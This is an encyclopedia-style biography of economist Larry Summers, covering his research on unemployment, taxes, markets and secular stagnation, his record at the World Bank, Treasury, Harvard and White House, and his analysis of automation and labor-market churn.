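# Larry Summers: economist, Treasury Secretary, Harvard president and commentator on AI

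## Training, career in outline and work as an economist

Lawrence Henry Summers (born November 30, 1954), known as Larry, is an American economist who has moved between universities and government for most of his career. He was Treasury Secretary under President Bill Clinton, president of Harvard University, and director of the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy advice in the White House, under President Barack Obama. From 2023 to 2025 he sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. His research dealt mainly with unemployment, taxation and financial markets, but the public knows him better for his forecasts, only some of which came true.

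His main posts:

- 1979–1982: assistant, then associate professor of economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)
- 1982–1983: domestic policy economist at President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers
- 1983–1991: professor of economics at Harvard
- 1991–1993: chief economist of the World Bank
- 1993–1995: Under Secretary of the Treasury for International Affairs
- 1995–1999: Deputy Secretary of the Treasury
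- 1999–2001: Secretary of the Treasury
- 2001–2006: president of Harvard
- 2006–2008: University Professor at Harvard, with part-time work at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw
- 2009–2010: director of the National Economic Council
- 2011–2026: University Professor at Harvard again, until he resigned at the end of the academic year
- November 2023–November 2025: member of OpenAI's board

Summers's parents were both economists at the University of Pennsylvania, and his uncles Paul Samuelson and Kenneth Arrow both won the Nobel prize in economics. His father had changed the family name from Samuelson. Summers entered MIT at 16 to study mathematics, soon switched to economics and graduated in 1975. At Harvard, Martin Feldstein, a specialist in public finance, supervised his doctoral thesis on the taxation of income from capital. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Summers had already taught at MIT for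 three years when he received the degree in 1982. The next year, at 28, he became one of the youngest tenured professors in Harvard's history. In 1993 he won the John Bates Clark Medal, then awarded every two years to an American economist under forty.

The best short guide to his work up to then is James Poterba's survey, *In Honor of Lawrence H. Summers* (1995). Poterba sorted the research into public finance, labor economics, financial economics and macroeconomics, and apologized for covering only a fraction of it. He told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that he had worked as Summers's research assistant while a college sophomore. The American Economic Association's medal citation, *Lawrence Summers, Clark Medalist 1993*, credits Summers with more than a hundred papers and praises his knack for finding evidence that separates rival explanations. Both texts are tributes, and Poterba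 was a frequent co-author, so it helps to look at how a few of the papers work.

### Unemployment, taxes and share prices

In *Labor Market Dynamics and Unemployment*, Clark and Summers (1979) agreed that most spells of unemployment are short, but denied that this supported the common view of unemployment as turnover. Most economists held that view in the 1970s, and a leading textbook by Rudiger Dornbusch and Stanley Fischer taught it. It held that people lose or leave a job, look for a few weeks and find another, so there are always people out of work, but not the same people for long. If that were right, many people would share the burden, few would suffer badly, and government should help people search faster, since the jobs would be there.

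In their example, twenty people begin a one-week spell of unemployment every week, and one person begins a twenty-week spell. The average spell lasts 40/21 weeks, or about 1.9. But the twenty short spells add up to twenty weeks of unemployment, the same as the single long one, so half of all unemployment falls on one in twenty-one of the people who become unemployed.

Government survey data, which follow the same people from month to month, showed the same pattern. In 1974, when unemployment was fairly low, 60 percent of spells of unemployment ended within a month, but spells of three months or more made up almost half of all unemployment. Forty-five percent of spells ended because the person stopped looking for work. Many of these people soon started looking again, so the official figures could record one long search as several short ones. Once Clark and Summers allowed for repeated spells,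 they traced over half of joblessness to people out of work for more than six months of the year. Ordinary turnover explained at most a quarter of unemployment in good times, and faster job search would do little to reduce the rest.

In a 1986 paper, Summers and Olivier Blanchard set out a theory of hysteresis, in which unemployment can settle at a higher level after a slump than before it. They tested the theory on several European countries, and Summers returned to it almost thirty years later in his work on stagnation.

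His early work on taxes started from a ratio that the economist James Tobin called q, which is the stock market's valuation of a company's capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If a machine costs $100 to build and the market values it at $120 once a company owns it, building more machines is profitable, and companies keep building them until the extra capital lowers the return. *Taxation and Corporate Investment* (Summers, 1981) used q to trace how a tax change affects investment. A lower tax raises expected after-tax profits, which raises share prices and therefore q, and a higher q leads companies to invest more. He estimated that abolishing the tax on capital gains would raise the amount of capital, relative to the size of the economy, by 18 percent in the long run, but that getting even halfway there would take more than a decade.

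The method also showed that a tax cut raising the value of existing capital gives a windfall to current shareholders, most of them wealthy, whether or not new investment follows. A tax credit for new investment avoids much of this, and the American Economic Association says his later papers provided the intellectual case for such incentives. The 18 percent figure depends on the strong assumption that investors demand the same after-tax return whatever the tax. Summers defended this assumption but called the evidence for it weak, and he found that even small permanent changes in that return would change investment a great deal.

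A second assumption in the reasoning is that share prices equal the present value of future dividends. Summers himself attacked this assumption five years later.

The efficient markets hypothesis holds, in the form he cared about, that share prices are rational estimates of what the shares will pay out. Its defenders pointed to a large number of tests that had found no usable pattern in past returns. In *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?* (1986), Summers asked how likely those tests were to find a pattern if the hypothesis were false. He wrote the logarithm of the market price as

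p = p* + u,

where p* stands for the true value and u for the market's error. The error fades slowly. Each month 98 percent of it survives and a new random shock joins it, so that half of any error is gone after about three years. He set the typical error at close to 30 percent, which is enormous.

Because errors fade, unusually high returns should tend to precede slightly lower ones, and the tests check for this negative correlation. In the example the correlation is −0.008, but with fifty years of monthly data its standard error is about 0.042, five times as large. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of months, so a tester would need just over 5,000 years of data to have an even chance of detecting the error.

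Speculators face the same problem as the economists. If the market is 28 percent too low, an investor who knows this can expect an extra return of 0.56 percent a month, but the market swings by about 6 percent a month. The investor could be right for years without being able to prove it, so Summers doubted that speculators would correct the mispricing.

This removes a piece of evidence for rational prices without showing that prices are irrational. Showing that requires evidence of the pattern itself, which Poterba and Summers looked for in *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices* (1988), using American data back to 1871 and data from 17 other countries. Returns tended to continue in the same direction over short periods and to reverse over long ones. They estimated the temporary part of American share prices at 15 to 25 percent of value. But they could not reject pure chance at the usual statistical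 threshold. They argued for a looser threshold because the tests are weak, although a looser one also lets in more false patterns.

### Secular stagnation

In 2013 Ben Bernanke's time as head of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was nearing its end, and Obama wanted Summers to succeed him. Senators of both parties objected, largely over the money Summers had earned from banks and hedge funds, and on September 15 he withdrew, writing that a confirmation would be "acrimonious". Less than eight weeks later he gave the speech that did most for his reputation as a macroeconomist, at the *IMF Fourteenth Annual Research Conference in Honor of Stanley Fischer* (2013). Fischer had co-written the textbook that Summers and Clark disputed in 1979.

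Summers revived the term "secular stagnation", in which "secular" means long-lasting. The Harvard economist Alvin Hansen had coined it in 1938, when population growth seemed to be slowing and he feared that businesses would run short of reasons to invest.

The argument starts from the interest rate as a price. The natural, or neutral, rate is the one at which households and companies want to save as much as businesses want to borrow and invest when everyone who wants work has it. Economists measure it in real terms, after subtracting inflation. If people want to save more, or businesses find less to invest in, the natural rate has to fall to make saving less attractive and borrowing more so.

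When the natural rate falls, the market rate ordinarily follows. But people can always hold cash, which pays zero, so a central bank cannot push the rate it sets far below zero. With inflation at 2 percent, the lowest real rate it can reach is about −2 percent. If the natural rate is −3 percent, the actual real rate is stuck a percentage point too high, and people try to save more than businesses want to invest. Because they spend less, sales fall, companies cut jobs, and incomes shrink until people can no longer afford the extra saving. Saving and investment then balance, but in a poorer economy. If inflation also falls, the lowest real rate the bank can reach rises and the gap widens.

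Summers said in a 2016 Harvard Magazine interview, *Larry Summers reflects on matters economic, educational, and political*, that very low interest rates may also feed financial bubbles. For this reason, his first proposition in *U.S. Economic Prospects* (Summers, 2014) was that adequate growth, full use of capacity and financial stability were becoming hard to achieve together. His main remedy was public investment. He argued that government should borrow the surplus savings that private businesses would not, and build infrastructure while interest rates were low.

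Growth data from the time fit Summers's account. *Secular Stagnation and Monetary Policy* (Summers 2016) reports that the dollar value of US output grew by an average of 5.4 percent a year from 1990 to 2007 and 3.7 percent a year from 2010 on. Summers also gave reasons why businesses might need less capital. Cochrane, a finance economist who disagreed with nearly all of his remedies, thought the best of these reasons was that new companies had become cheap to start: "It doesn't take a lot of money to build apps."

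Bernanke made the best-known objection in 2015, a year after leaving the Federal Reserve, in Brookings' *Why are interest rates so low, part 2*. He argued that if real rates were going to stay negative indefinitely, almost any investment would be profitable. Even levelling the Rocky Mountains to save the fuel that trains and cars burn climbing them would be worthwhile, because a tiny saving repeated forever outweighs any cost. He therefore doubted that the natural rate could stay below zero for long. Bernanke had learned this argument in graduate school from Paul Samuelson, Summers's uncle.

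Summers replied within days in *On Secular Stagnation*. According to the summary in Bruegel's *Secular stagnation and capital flows* (2015), he answered that we observe negative real rates whatever theory implies, and that theory allows for them anyway, because credit markets are imperfect, investors do not live for ever, property is taxed every year and ownership is never permanently secure. An investor who flattened a mountain therefore could not count on collecting the savings in the year 2500.

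The reply correctly shows that the natural rate can be negative, but Cochrane had raised the harder question of how negative in 2014. A common estimate put the rate at about −0.5 percent, and inflation of 2 percent already let the real rate go well below that. He thought the natural rate would have to be around −4 or −5 percent for the floor to do serious harm, and he knew of no sensible model that kept it there. He blamed slow growth on distortions in the economy, which more spending would not remove.

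Interest rates have since risen, which is evidence against the hypothesis as a description of the present, though it may still be right about the 2010s. In a 2025 interview with Zeballos-Roig, *Larry Summers on inflation, recession risks, Trump vs. the Fed, and more*, Summers himself put the neutral rate nearer 4 percent, before subtracting inflation.

### The forecasts of 2016 and 2021

In 2016 Summers warned that a victory for Donald Trump in that year's presidential election would bring a protracted recession within 18 months. The forecast was wrong. Trump won in November, when unemployment was 4.7 percent, and 18 months later it was 3.8 percent and the economy was still growing. The next recession began in February 2020, with the pandemic, and lasted two months. By 2025 Summers had a more cautious view of populist programs, telling Zeballos-Roig that they often do fairly well in the very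 short run and badly in the long run.

In February 2021, President Joe Biden was proposing the American Rescue Plan, a $1.9 trillion pandemic relief package. Summers, a Democrat known for saying that the economy had too little demand, warned that the plan risked overheating it. An economy overheats when households, companies and government together try to buy more than it can produce, so the extra spending raises prices instead of output.

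Congress passed the plan in March 2021. Annual consumer price inflation rose from 1.4 percent in January 2021 to 7.0 percent in December and 9.1 percent in June 2022, the highest rate in four decades. Unemployment fell from 6.3 to 3.6 percent over the same period.

Inflation rose as Summers had warned, but how far he was right about its cause is still unresolved. Zeballos-Roig notes that liberal economists instead blamed supply chains disrupted by the pandemic. Price figures cannot settle the question, because too much spending and too few goods both push prices up. The fall in unemployment is consistent with an overheating economy, but it also reflects businesses reopening after the pandemic.

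By June 2023 inflation had fallen to 3.0 percent while unemployment was still 3.6 percent. If overheating from excess spending had been the only cause of the inflation, bringing it down should have eliminated more jobs.

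## Decisions at the World Bank, the Treasury, Harvard and the White House

Summers was a professor when he made the forecasts of 2016 and 2021, and he had no power to act on them. For most of the period from 1991 to 2010, he held posts where his judgments became policy or helped shape it. He began as chief economist of the World Bank, which lends to the governments of developing countries, and directed its research.

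### The World Bank, 1991–1993

At the Bank's 1992 annual meeting, Summers argued that educating girls "may well be the highest return investment available in the developing world". The published speech, *Investing in All the People* (Summers, 1994), describes how poor parents keep their daughters home from school because they expect only their sons to earn. Without schooling, the girls earn little, which confirms the expectation.

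He calculated that an extra year of primary school for 1,000 girls in India cost $32,000. From surveys of mothers' schooling, family size and child health, he estimated that it would later prevent 43 infant deaths, two maternal deaths and 300 births. He valued these results at what clinics and family planning programs would have to spend to achieve them, about $109,000, because he declined to put a price on a life. Since the girls would not have children for years, he discounted this at 5 percent a year over 15 years, which left $52,000. That was more than the schooling cost, even before he counted any rise in the girls' wages.

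More than two-thirds of that benefit comes from the averted births. Without them, the Indian figure falls to about $16,500, half the cost of the schooling. The estimate also assumes that schooling itself causes the benefit, although families that send their daughters to school may differ from others in many ways. Summers cited studies that adjusted for income and men's education. He estimated that raising girls' enrollment to match boys' across the developing world would cost $3.2 billion a year, less than a quarter of one percent of those countries' output.

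The memo he signed on December 12, 1991, is far better known. The page that reached the press early the next year suggested that the Bank should encourage polluting industries to move to poor countries. It gave three reasons. Measured by the earnings that sick people lose, the harm from pollution is smallest where wages are lowest. The first units of pollution do less damage than later ones, so clean places can absorb more. People care more about clean air once they are richer and live long enough to develop diseases such as prostate cancer. In its most notorious sentence, the memo called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable".

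Summers told The Harvard Crimson at the time that he had written the memo "using irony" and did not favor valuing lives by future earnings. At a Senate hearing in 1993, he said that his office had drafted it and he had not reviewed it carefully enough before signing.

Lant Pritchett, a young economist on his staff, gave a fuller account in Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001). Summers had asked him to review a draft report that claimed free trade would necessarily help the environment in developing countries, which Pritchett doubted. He wrote a seven-page memo with an "ironic aside" that if dumping pollution on poor countries raised the world's overall welfare, the Bank ought to endorse that too. Summers skimmed the memo and sent it on under his own name. Pritchett says someone then joined the memo's heading to the sentences on pollution and leaked the result as a one-page proposal.

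The Nation's *Larry Summers's Ghosts* doubts that Summers would have taken the blame for a forgery for so many years. Pritchett says Summers insisted on answering for whatever he signed, which would also explain why he told the Crimson that he wrote it. Pritchett was hardly neutral, since by 2001 he taught at Harvard, which had just chosen Summers as its president. But the leaked page gives his account some support. Its last remark is that moral objections to moving pollution would apply equally to every Bank proposal for liberalization, which fits a criticism of the Bank's reasoning better than a plan to move waste.

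The memo's argument could be valid even if it was ironic. In *Pollution Transfers and School Vouchers*, Hausman and McPherson (2006) treat it as standard welfare economics. Suppose a factory's fumes cost $10 million in lost earnings in a rich country and would cost $1 million in a poor one. Moving the factory saves $9 million. If the rich country pays the poor one $3 million to accept it, both gain. If it pays nothing, the poor country loses $1 million, but a cost–benefit analysis still counts a $9 million gain because the winners could have compensated the losers. Hausman and McPherson point out that only the paid transfer benefits both countries. An economist who recommends the unpaid one has to assume that gains to the rich can justify uncompensated harm to the poor, which is a moral premise. In the book's appendix, *How Could Ethics Matter to Economics?*, they conclude that arguments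 like the memo's "do not address only factual questions".

### The Treasury, 1993–2001

Summers's first large task at the Treasury was responding to Mexico's financial crisis. In December 1994 the Mexican government let the peso fall, and investors stopped renewing loans to the government whose repayments were tied to the dollar. Congress would not approve loan guarantees, so early in 1995 the Clinton administration offered up to $20 billion from a Treasury fund for stabilizing currencies. Summers played a leading part in the rescue. Critics said it protected investors who had earned high interest for taking a risk, and so encouraged more reckless lending. The Harvard Crimson also mentions complaints that he had sugarcoated Mexico's finances. Mexico went through a deep recession but repaid the loans early, in January 1997, with interest.

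Later that year a currency crisis spread from Thailand to much of East Asia, and Summers pressed South Korea to raise interest rates and balance its budget. Korean banks and companies owed dollars, so each fall in the won made their debts harder to repay. High interest rates were meant to give investors a reason to keep their money in won. Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz criticized using such policies in a recession. Stiglitz, who by then held Summers's old post at the World Bank, argued that high rates bankrupt companies with large debts, which drives investors out of the country, so the currency may fall anyway.

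South Korea's economy shrank by about 5 percent in 1998 and grew by more than 10 percent in 1999. The rebound is weak evidence for the original program, because the Korean government and the International Monetary Fund had relaxed it during 1998. In the American crisis a decade later, Summers favored a large deficit. The two positions are consistent because the United States borrows in its own currency, but in hindsight the Korean advice looks like the weaker of the two.

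The decision critics most often hold against Summers concerned over-the-counter derivatives. These are private contracts between two parties, made off an exchange, whose value depends on another asset, such as a bond or a currency. On May 7, 1998, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), under Brooksley Born, published questions about whether this market needed more regulation. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to bar the CFTC temporarily from writing new rules. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, supported this "standstill" before a House committee in *The regulation of OTC derivatives* (Greenspan, 1998).

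Summers made the Treasury's case to the Senate agriculture committee on July 30, in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*. He began by explaining that the law required certain futures contracts to trade on an exchange, and that the CFTC had no power to exempt them. If private swaps counted as futures, some existing contracts would be illegal and unenforceable. He argued that the CFTC had cast doubt on a market with a face value of around $26 trillion merely by raising the question, and that dealers might move abroad.

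Summers conceded that derivatives "can also be abused". But he saw two reasons for government to regulate such markets, to protect retail investors from fraud and to prevent manipulation, and he thought neither seemed to apply. The parties were mostly sophisticated institutions that could protect themselves, and a trader could not easily corner the supply of a financial instrument, as one might with a crop. He concluded that "proponents of such regulation must bear the burden of demonstrating that need."

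The legal worry was reasonable, and the CFTC itself had said in 1989 that swaps were not appropriately regulated as futures. The economic argument had a gap, because Summers mentioned that derivatives might worsen a market crash but left out of his two reasons for regulating the danger that one large dealer's failure would bring down the firms it owed money to. He also held his opponents to a higher standard than himself, asking them to demonstrate a need for regulation while he relied on what market participants had told the Treasury, including a story about a software company that "is said to have" chosen Britain.

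Born told the same committee, in *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1998), that she had "significant concerns" about a proposal that would stop her agency from acting. Less than two months later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held enormous derivatives positions, came close to collapse. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared what a sudden failure would do to the fund's trading partners, the sophisticated institutions that Summers had expected to look after themselves, so it persuaded a group of banks to put $3.6 billion into the fund.

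The episode did not change the policy. In November 1999, after Born had left, a working group chaired by Summers unanimously recommended giving the market "legal certainty", as the Treasury Department (1999) announced. The Treasury Department (2000) told Congress the following July that the Commodity Futures Modernization Act would put many of the group's recommendations into law. Clinton signed the act that December, placing most private derivatives between large institutions outside the CFTC's authority.

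Summers also supported the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act of 1999, calling it "a system for the 21st century". The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 had separated commercial banks, which take deposits, from investment banks, which issue and trade securities. The new law removed most of what remained of that barrier.

The case that these choices contributed to the financial crisis of 2008 is stronger for derivatives. The insurer American International Group (AIG) had sold credit default swaps, derivatives that promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities. When those securities lost value, AIG could not meet its obligations, and the government rescued it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, blames the deregulation for letting such failures threaten the whole system. Nobody can know whether Born would have written rules that applied to AIG, which sold most of its mortgage swaps years after she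 left. Later officials could have asked Congress to change the law, but the act of 2000 made it much harder for any regulator to write such rules.

The repeal of Glass–Steagall probably mattered less. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks that had never merged with a big commercial bank, and AIG was an insurer, so the old barrier between commercial and investment banking would not have stopped any of them. The critics' best example is Citigroup, which combined both kinds of banking and needed a large rescue.

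In March 2009 Summers called the lack of supervision at AIG "outrageous". A year later Clinton said that Summers's advice to him on derivatives had been wrong.

### Harvard, 2001–2006

As president of Harvard, Summers wanted to expand science, build a new campus across the river in Allston, revise the undergraduate curriculum and admit more students from poorer families. He told Harvard Magazine in 2016 that the greatest threat to the university was complacency and "an excessive attachment to tradition", a view he traced to his inaugural speech. In 2004 Harvard stopped asking parents who earned less than $40,000 a year to contribute to the cost of college. In a 2005 letter in the Harvard Gazette, he reported that the economic diversity of Harvard's classes had begun to increase.

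His manner made him enemies early at Harvard. In October 2001 he met Cornel West, a prominent professor of African American studies, and questioned his work and his grading. West rejected the criticism, took the story to the national press and left for Princeton.

On January 14, 2005, Summers spoke at a private conference on diversity in science and engineering. He said that he was speaking unofficially and that he had agreed to attempt "provocation". His subject was why so few women held tenured posts in these fields at top universities. The transcript, *Remarks at NBER Conference on Diversifying the Science & Engineering Workforce* (Summers, 2005), records three hypotheses, which he thought probably ranked in this order of importance:

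1. **"The high-powered job hypothesis."** The most prestigious jobs demand near-total commitment, which more married men than married women have historically been willing to give.
2. **"Different availability of aptitude at the high end."** Whatever the averages, men's abilities vary more than women's, so that more men have extremely high (and extremely low) ability.
3. **"Different socialization and patterns of discrimination in a search."** Girls and boys learn to want different careers, and the people who make appointments prefer candidates like themselves.

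The second hypothesis caused most of the anger. Summers started from school tests in which the top 5 percent had two boys for every girl, and inferred that boys' scores were about 20 percent more spread out. He supposed that leading physics departments recruit from the top one in 5,000 or 10,000 people, and extrapolated to a ratio of five men for every woman in that group.

He said the calculation was surely wrong "twenty different ways", and its result does depend heavily on its assumptions. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves with equal averages, a 20 percent difference in standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, gives about eleven men per woman at three and a half standard deviations above the average and more than twenty at four. Test scores from the top 5 percent of schoolchildren cannot show whether the curves keep that shape so far out. Summers accepted that the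 tests predict scientific success poorly. He argued, without giving evidence, that whatever abilities do matter probably vary more among men too.

He doubted that discrimination was the main cause, because of an argument by the economist Gary Becker. If most universities were turning away excellent women, one that did not discriminate could hire them cheaply and build a remarkable department, and Summers saw few examples of this. But the argument works only if the unprejudiced university can recognize the women others have overlooked, and it does not account for discrimination that drives women out before they apply.

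The engineer Denice Denton, who was in the audience, wrote in *President Summers' remarks offer global 'teachable moment'* that Summers had succeeded in being provocative but had failed to speak as anyone other than Harvard's president. His position made the remarks harder to treat as an academic exercise. The previous year, women had received only four of 32 offers of tenured posts in Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, a result he called unacceptable. He apologized repeatedly, and in a February letter to the faculty Summers (2005) called it vital to encourage women to pursue science at the highest levels.

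On March 15 the same faculty voted by secret ballot on the motion "The Faculty lacks confidence in the leadership of Lawrence H. Summers." It passed 218 to 185, with 18 abstentions, according to the Harvard Gazette's *FAS votes on motions concerning president* (2005). A milder motion, which regretted both his statements about women and his "managerial approach", passed 253 to 137. The Harvard Crimson described the votes as non-binding and unprecedented at Harvard. Only the Harvard Corporation, the university's governing board, could remove Summers, and it backed him. In a Crimson poll, 57 percent of the students who responded opposed his resignation and 19 percent supported it.

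He lost further support over Andrei Shleifer, a Harvard economist and close friend. Shleifer had advised Russia's privatization program under an American government contract, and the US government sued him and Harvard over investments he made in Russia at the time. In August 2005 Harvard settled for $26.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and Shleifer agreed to pay $2 million. Summers had recused himself from the case, but some colleagues were angry that Shleifer kept his professorship. According to the former dean Harry Lewis, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Summers and discontents*, most professors knew little about the case until January 2006. That month a magazine published *How Harvard lost Russia* (McClintick, 2006), and someone left copies in faculty pigeonholes. On February 21, a week before a second no-confidence vote was due, Summers announced that he would resign at the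 end of June.

### The White House, 2009–2010

In December 2008, with the economy shrinking fast, Summers and the rest of Barack Obama's incoming economic team sent the president-elect a 57-page memo. Its options for a stimulus package of tax cuts and government spending to revive demand ranged from about $550 billion to just under $900 billion.

The journalist Noam Scheiber obtained an earlier draft. *The Memo that Larry Summers Didn't Want Obama to See* (Scheiber, 2012) recounts that Christina Romer, soon to be Obama's chief White House economist, had calculated that it would take about $1.8 trillion to close, by early 2011, the gap between what the economy produced and what it could produce. Summers dismissed the figure as impractical. Romer came back with $1.2 trillion, which he at first seemed willing to include. With less than a day to go he cut that too, calling it "nonplanetary",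 his word for ludicrous. He agreed with Romer that more stimulus would be better, but he thought that Congress would never pass so much and that Obama's political advisers would stop taking the economists seriously.

Peter Orszag, the incoming budget director, opposed the larger package but thought Obama should have seen it. "I do not think it's the role of the economic team to play politics," he told Scheiber. At the December 16 meeting, Romer mentioned her preference for more than a trillion dollars only in passing.

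Congress passed a $787 billion stimulus package in February 2009, but unemployment still reached 10 percent that October. Summers has since agreed that the stimulus was too small, and blames Congress. In a radio interview, WKAR's *Larry Summers Says Latest Coronavirus Stimulus Needs Restraint* (2021), he said his memo had warned that doing too little was the greater danger, and that senators, including the Democrats Kent Conrad and Byron Dorgan, had limited the size of the stimulus. He gave the same defense in *Larry Summers — AGI and the Next Industrial Revolution* (Walker, 2024). The Senate vote supports his account, since the final bill received exactly the 60 votes it needed.

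His critics doubt that politics fully explains the size of the stimulus. CEPR's *Larry Summers and the Size of the Stimulus on Marketplace Radio* (2011) asks why neither he nor Obama admitted after the vote that the package was too small. The political scientist Jonathan Bernstein argued in Washington Monthly that the administration could have won more aid for state and local governments in the fall of 2009, when Democrats held 60 Senate seats. A writer in Truthout objected that the December memo did not read like the work of people who wanted a larger stimulus but were yielding to politics.

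Romer's draft largely explains that last puzzle, because Summers had removed the evidence that she wanted more. Scheiber thinks that Congress would certainly have rejected $1.8 trillion, but that Obama might have felt more urgency if he had known how far short he was. Summers was probably right about Congress, but he made a political judgment on the president's behalf and left out the number Obama needed to question it.

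Summers has stressed what the administration avoided. He told Harvard Magazine that the economic statistics in late 2008 were worse by almost any measure than those of late 1929, but that the outcome was "infinitely better". He left the White House around the end of 2010, most likely in December. Accounts give the month as November, December or January, and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists only the year, but the White House had announced in September that he would return to Harvard at the end of the year.

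## Lectures, data and interviews on automation and AI

Back at Harvard, Summers gave a lecture in 2013 honoring Martin Feldstein, his old thesis supervisor, which he published as *Economic Possibilities for Our Children* (Summers, 2014). In it he returned to whether machines could leave people without work, a question he had thought settled since his student days. He recalled that students at MIT in the early 1970s were taught that "stupid" people feared automation would destroy all the jobs, like the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. "Smart" people, such as the MIT economist Robert Solow, understood that more output meant more income, and so more demand for workers. Summers said he was "not so completely certain now" that the "smart" people were right.

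### Machines and jobs, 2013–2015

Summers based his doubts on employment figures for men aged 25 to 54, the group that society most expects to work. In the 1950s and 1960s, about one in 20 of them had no job. Summers removed the effect of the business cycle, extended the trend by a decade and predicted that between one in seven and one in six would be out of work. The share in 2023 was about one in seven, the low end of his range. But the trend doesn't explain why fewer men work, and Summers accepted that disability benefits discourage some of them from working.

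To explain what technology might be doing, he offered what he called a "metaphor". Economists usually write output as

Y = F(K, L),

where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is labor. Extra machines then raise wages, because each worker has more to work with. Summers supposed that some machines could instead do exactly what workers do:

Y = F(βK, L + λ(1 − β)K).

A share β of the capital is used as conventional capital. The rest replaces workers, and each unit of it does the work of λ workers. Owners divide their capital between the two uses until both earn the same return.

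For example, suppose an economy has 300 machines and 100 workers, and its output is the square root of the product of the two numbers, or about 173. If each machine can now replace one worker, owners will switch 100 machines to doing so. That leaves 200 ordinary machines and the equivalent of 200 workers, and output rises to 200. But labor is now twice as plentiful and has fewer machines to work with, so the wage falls by 42 percent and the workers' share of income drops from a half to a quarter. Buying more machines does not raise the wage, because owners divide the new ones between both uses.

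Summers thought this resembled what was already happening in the United States, where profits were taking a growing share of income. He expected the trend to continue for a generation, and thought some kinds of workers might no longer earn enough to live on.

He took a second idea from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. Light had become vastly cheaper to produce, but most people want it to be dark at night, so lighting, a major industry in the age of candles, had become trivial. Rapid progress in some industries can therefore leave people working mostly in the slower ones. According to the official price index, television sets became 95 percent cheaper between the early 1980s and 2012, while the price of college rose sevenfold.

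Summers seemed to change sides on February 19, 2015, at a panel held by the Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at the Brookings Institution. Also on the panel was Erik Brynjolfsson, a leading advocate of the view that digital machines were transforming work. In the partial transcript that Summers (2015) published, he pointed out that output per hour should be rising quickly whether machines help workers or replace them, but its growth had been "dismal" for a dozen years. He added that if technology raises productivity only after a long delay, it cannot already have put large numbers of people out of work, just as a store does not fire its cashiers before its new checkout system works.

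He also dismissed retraining as an "evasion". Wages were rising by only 2 percent a year, which suggested to him that employers were not short of workers, so a trained person would take a job that someone else would have had. He thought the economy needed more demand, as his theory of secular stagnation implied.

Mike Konczal, an economist at a liberal think tank, gave a delighted account in the Roosevelt Institute's *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015). Two weeks later a reporter asked Summers what he had meant. In The Washington Post's *Robots are hurting middle class workers and education won't solve the problem* (2015), he replied that a wave of innovation that replaces labor was probably in its "early innings". He said technology had likely been an important cause of inequality, though not the only one or necessarily the largest. The next day,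 in the Roosevelt Institute's *What are the Robots Doing?* (2015), Konczal wrote that he did not think they disagreed, because he had been writing about whether robots explained the weak recovery.

The lecture and the panel are mostly consistent. The lecture dealt with a trend over generations and the panel with a slump of a few years, and on the panel Summers repeated his worry about men without jobs and his example of lighting. But his objection to Brynjolfsson also applies to his own equation, in which replacing workers raises output. If such replacement had already been holding wages down, productivity should have been growing faster. In 2013 he had suggested a possible explanation, that progress in shrinking industries barely moves the national figures. On the panel he said he had not heard the two facts satisfactorily reconciled. He was firmer in a later interview, Axios's *Summers: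 Automation is the middle class' worst enemy*, where he called the falling demand for labor "one of the defining trends" of the previous 40 years.

### A century of changing occupations

Summers later helped measure how fast work had been changing. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, used census records going back to 1880 and more recent household surveys to calculate the share of American jobs in each of 20 groups of occupations. They then added up how much each group's share changed over a decade, counting rises and falls alike, and called the total "churn". Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, adding 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points to the total.

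Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970, when farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points and transportation's fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars displaced the railroads. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest in the data. Anxiety about automation was high during those years, and one famous study estimated that nearly half of American jobs were at risk from computers.

The churn measure counts people by job title, so it doesn't detect changes in the work they do within a job. If AI changed the work of accountants without changing their number, churn would stay at zero. In Harvard's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?*, Summers gave an example of a change the measure does detect. Only a few people once used keyboards, and now everybody does, but fewer people have typing as their whole job.

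The study describes four recent shifts:

- From 2016 to 2022, low-paid and middle-paid jobs each lost about 2 points of their share of employment, and high-paid jobs gained just over 4. In the 2000s jobs had grown at both the top and the bottom.
- Low-paid service jobs, such as cleaning and preparing food, stopped growing in the 2010s.
- Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024.
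- Retail sales jobs shrank from 7.5 to 5.7 percent of employment between 2013 and 2023. There were 850,000 fewer of them, although the economy had added 19 million jobs.

The timing makes it hard to attribute all this to AI. Churn from 2010 to 2019 was among the lowest in the series. From 2010 to 2022 it was higher than in any period since the 1970s, so most of the jump came with the pandemic, although a twelve-year window also gives changes longer to add up than a ten-year one. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, too late to have caused any of it. The older kind of AI that online stores use to recommend products and manage stock might have contributed, but the pandemic drove shoppers to those stores at the same time.

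Deming thinks the pandemic sped up something that was going to happen anyway. The retail figures support him, since the decline in retail began before 2020. Service jobs fit his view less well, because rising wages are the likelier reason they stopped growing. The churn should fade if the pandemic caused most of it, while AI should keep it high. The January 2025 version of *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) still left open which would happen.

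### AI and economic growth

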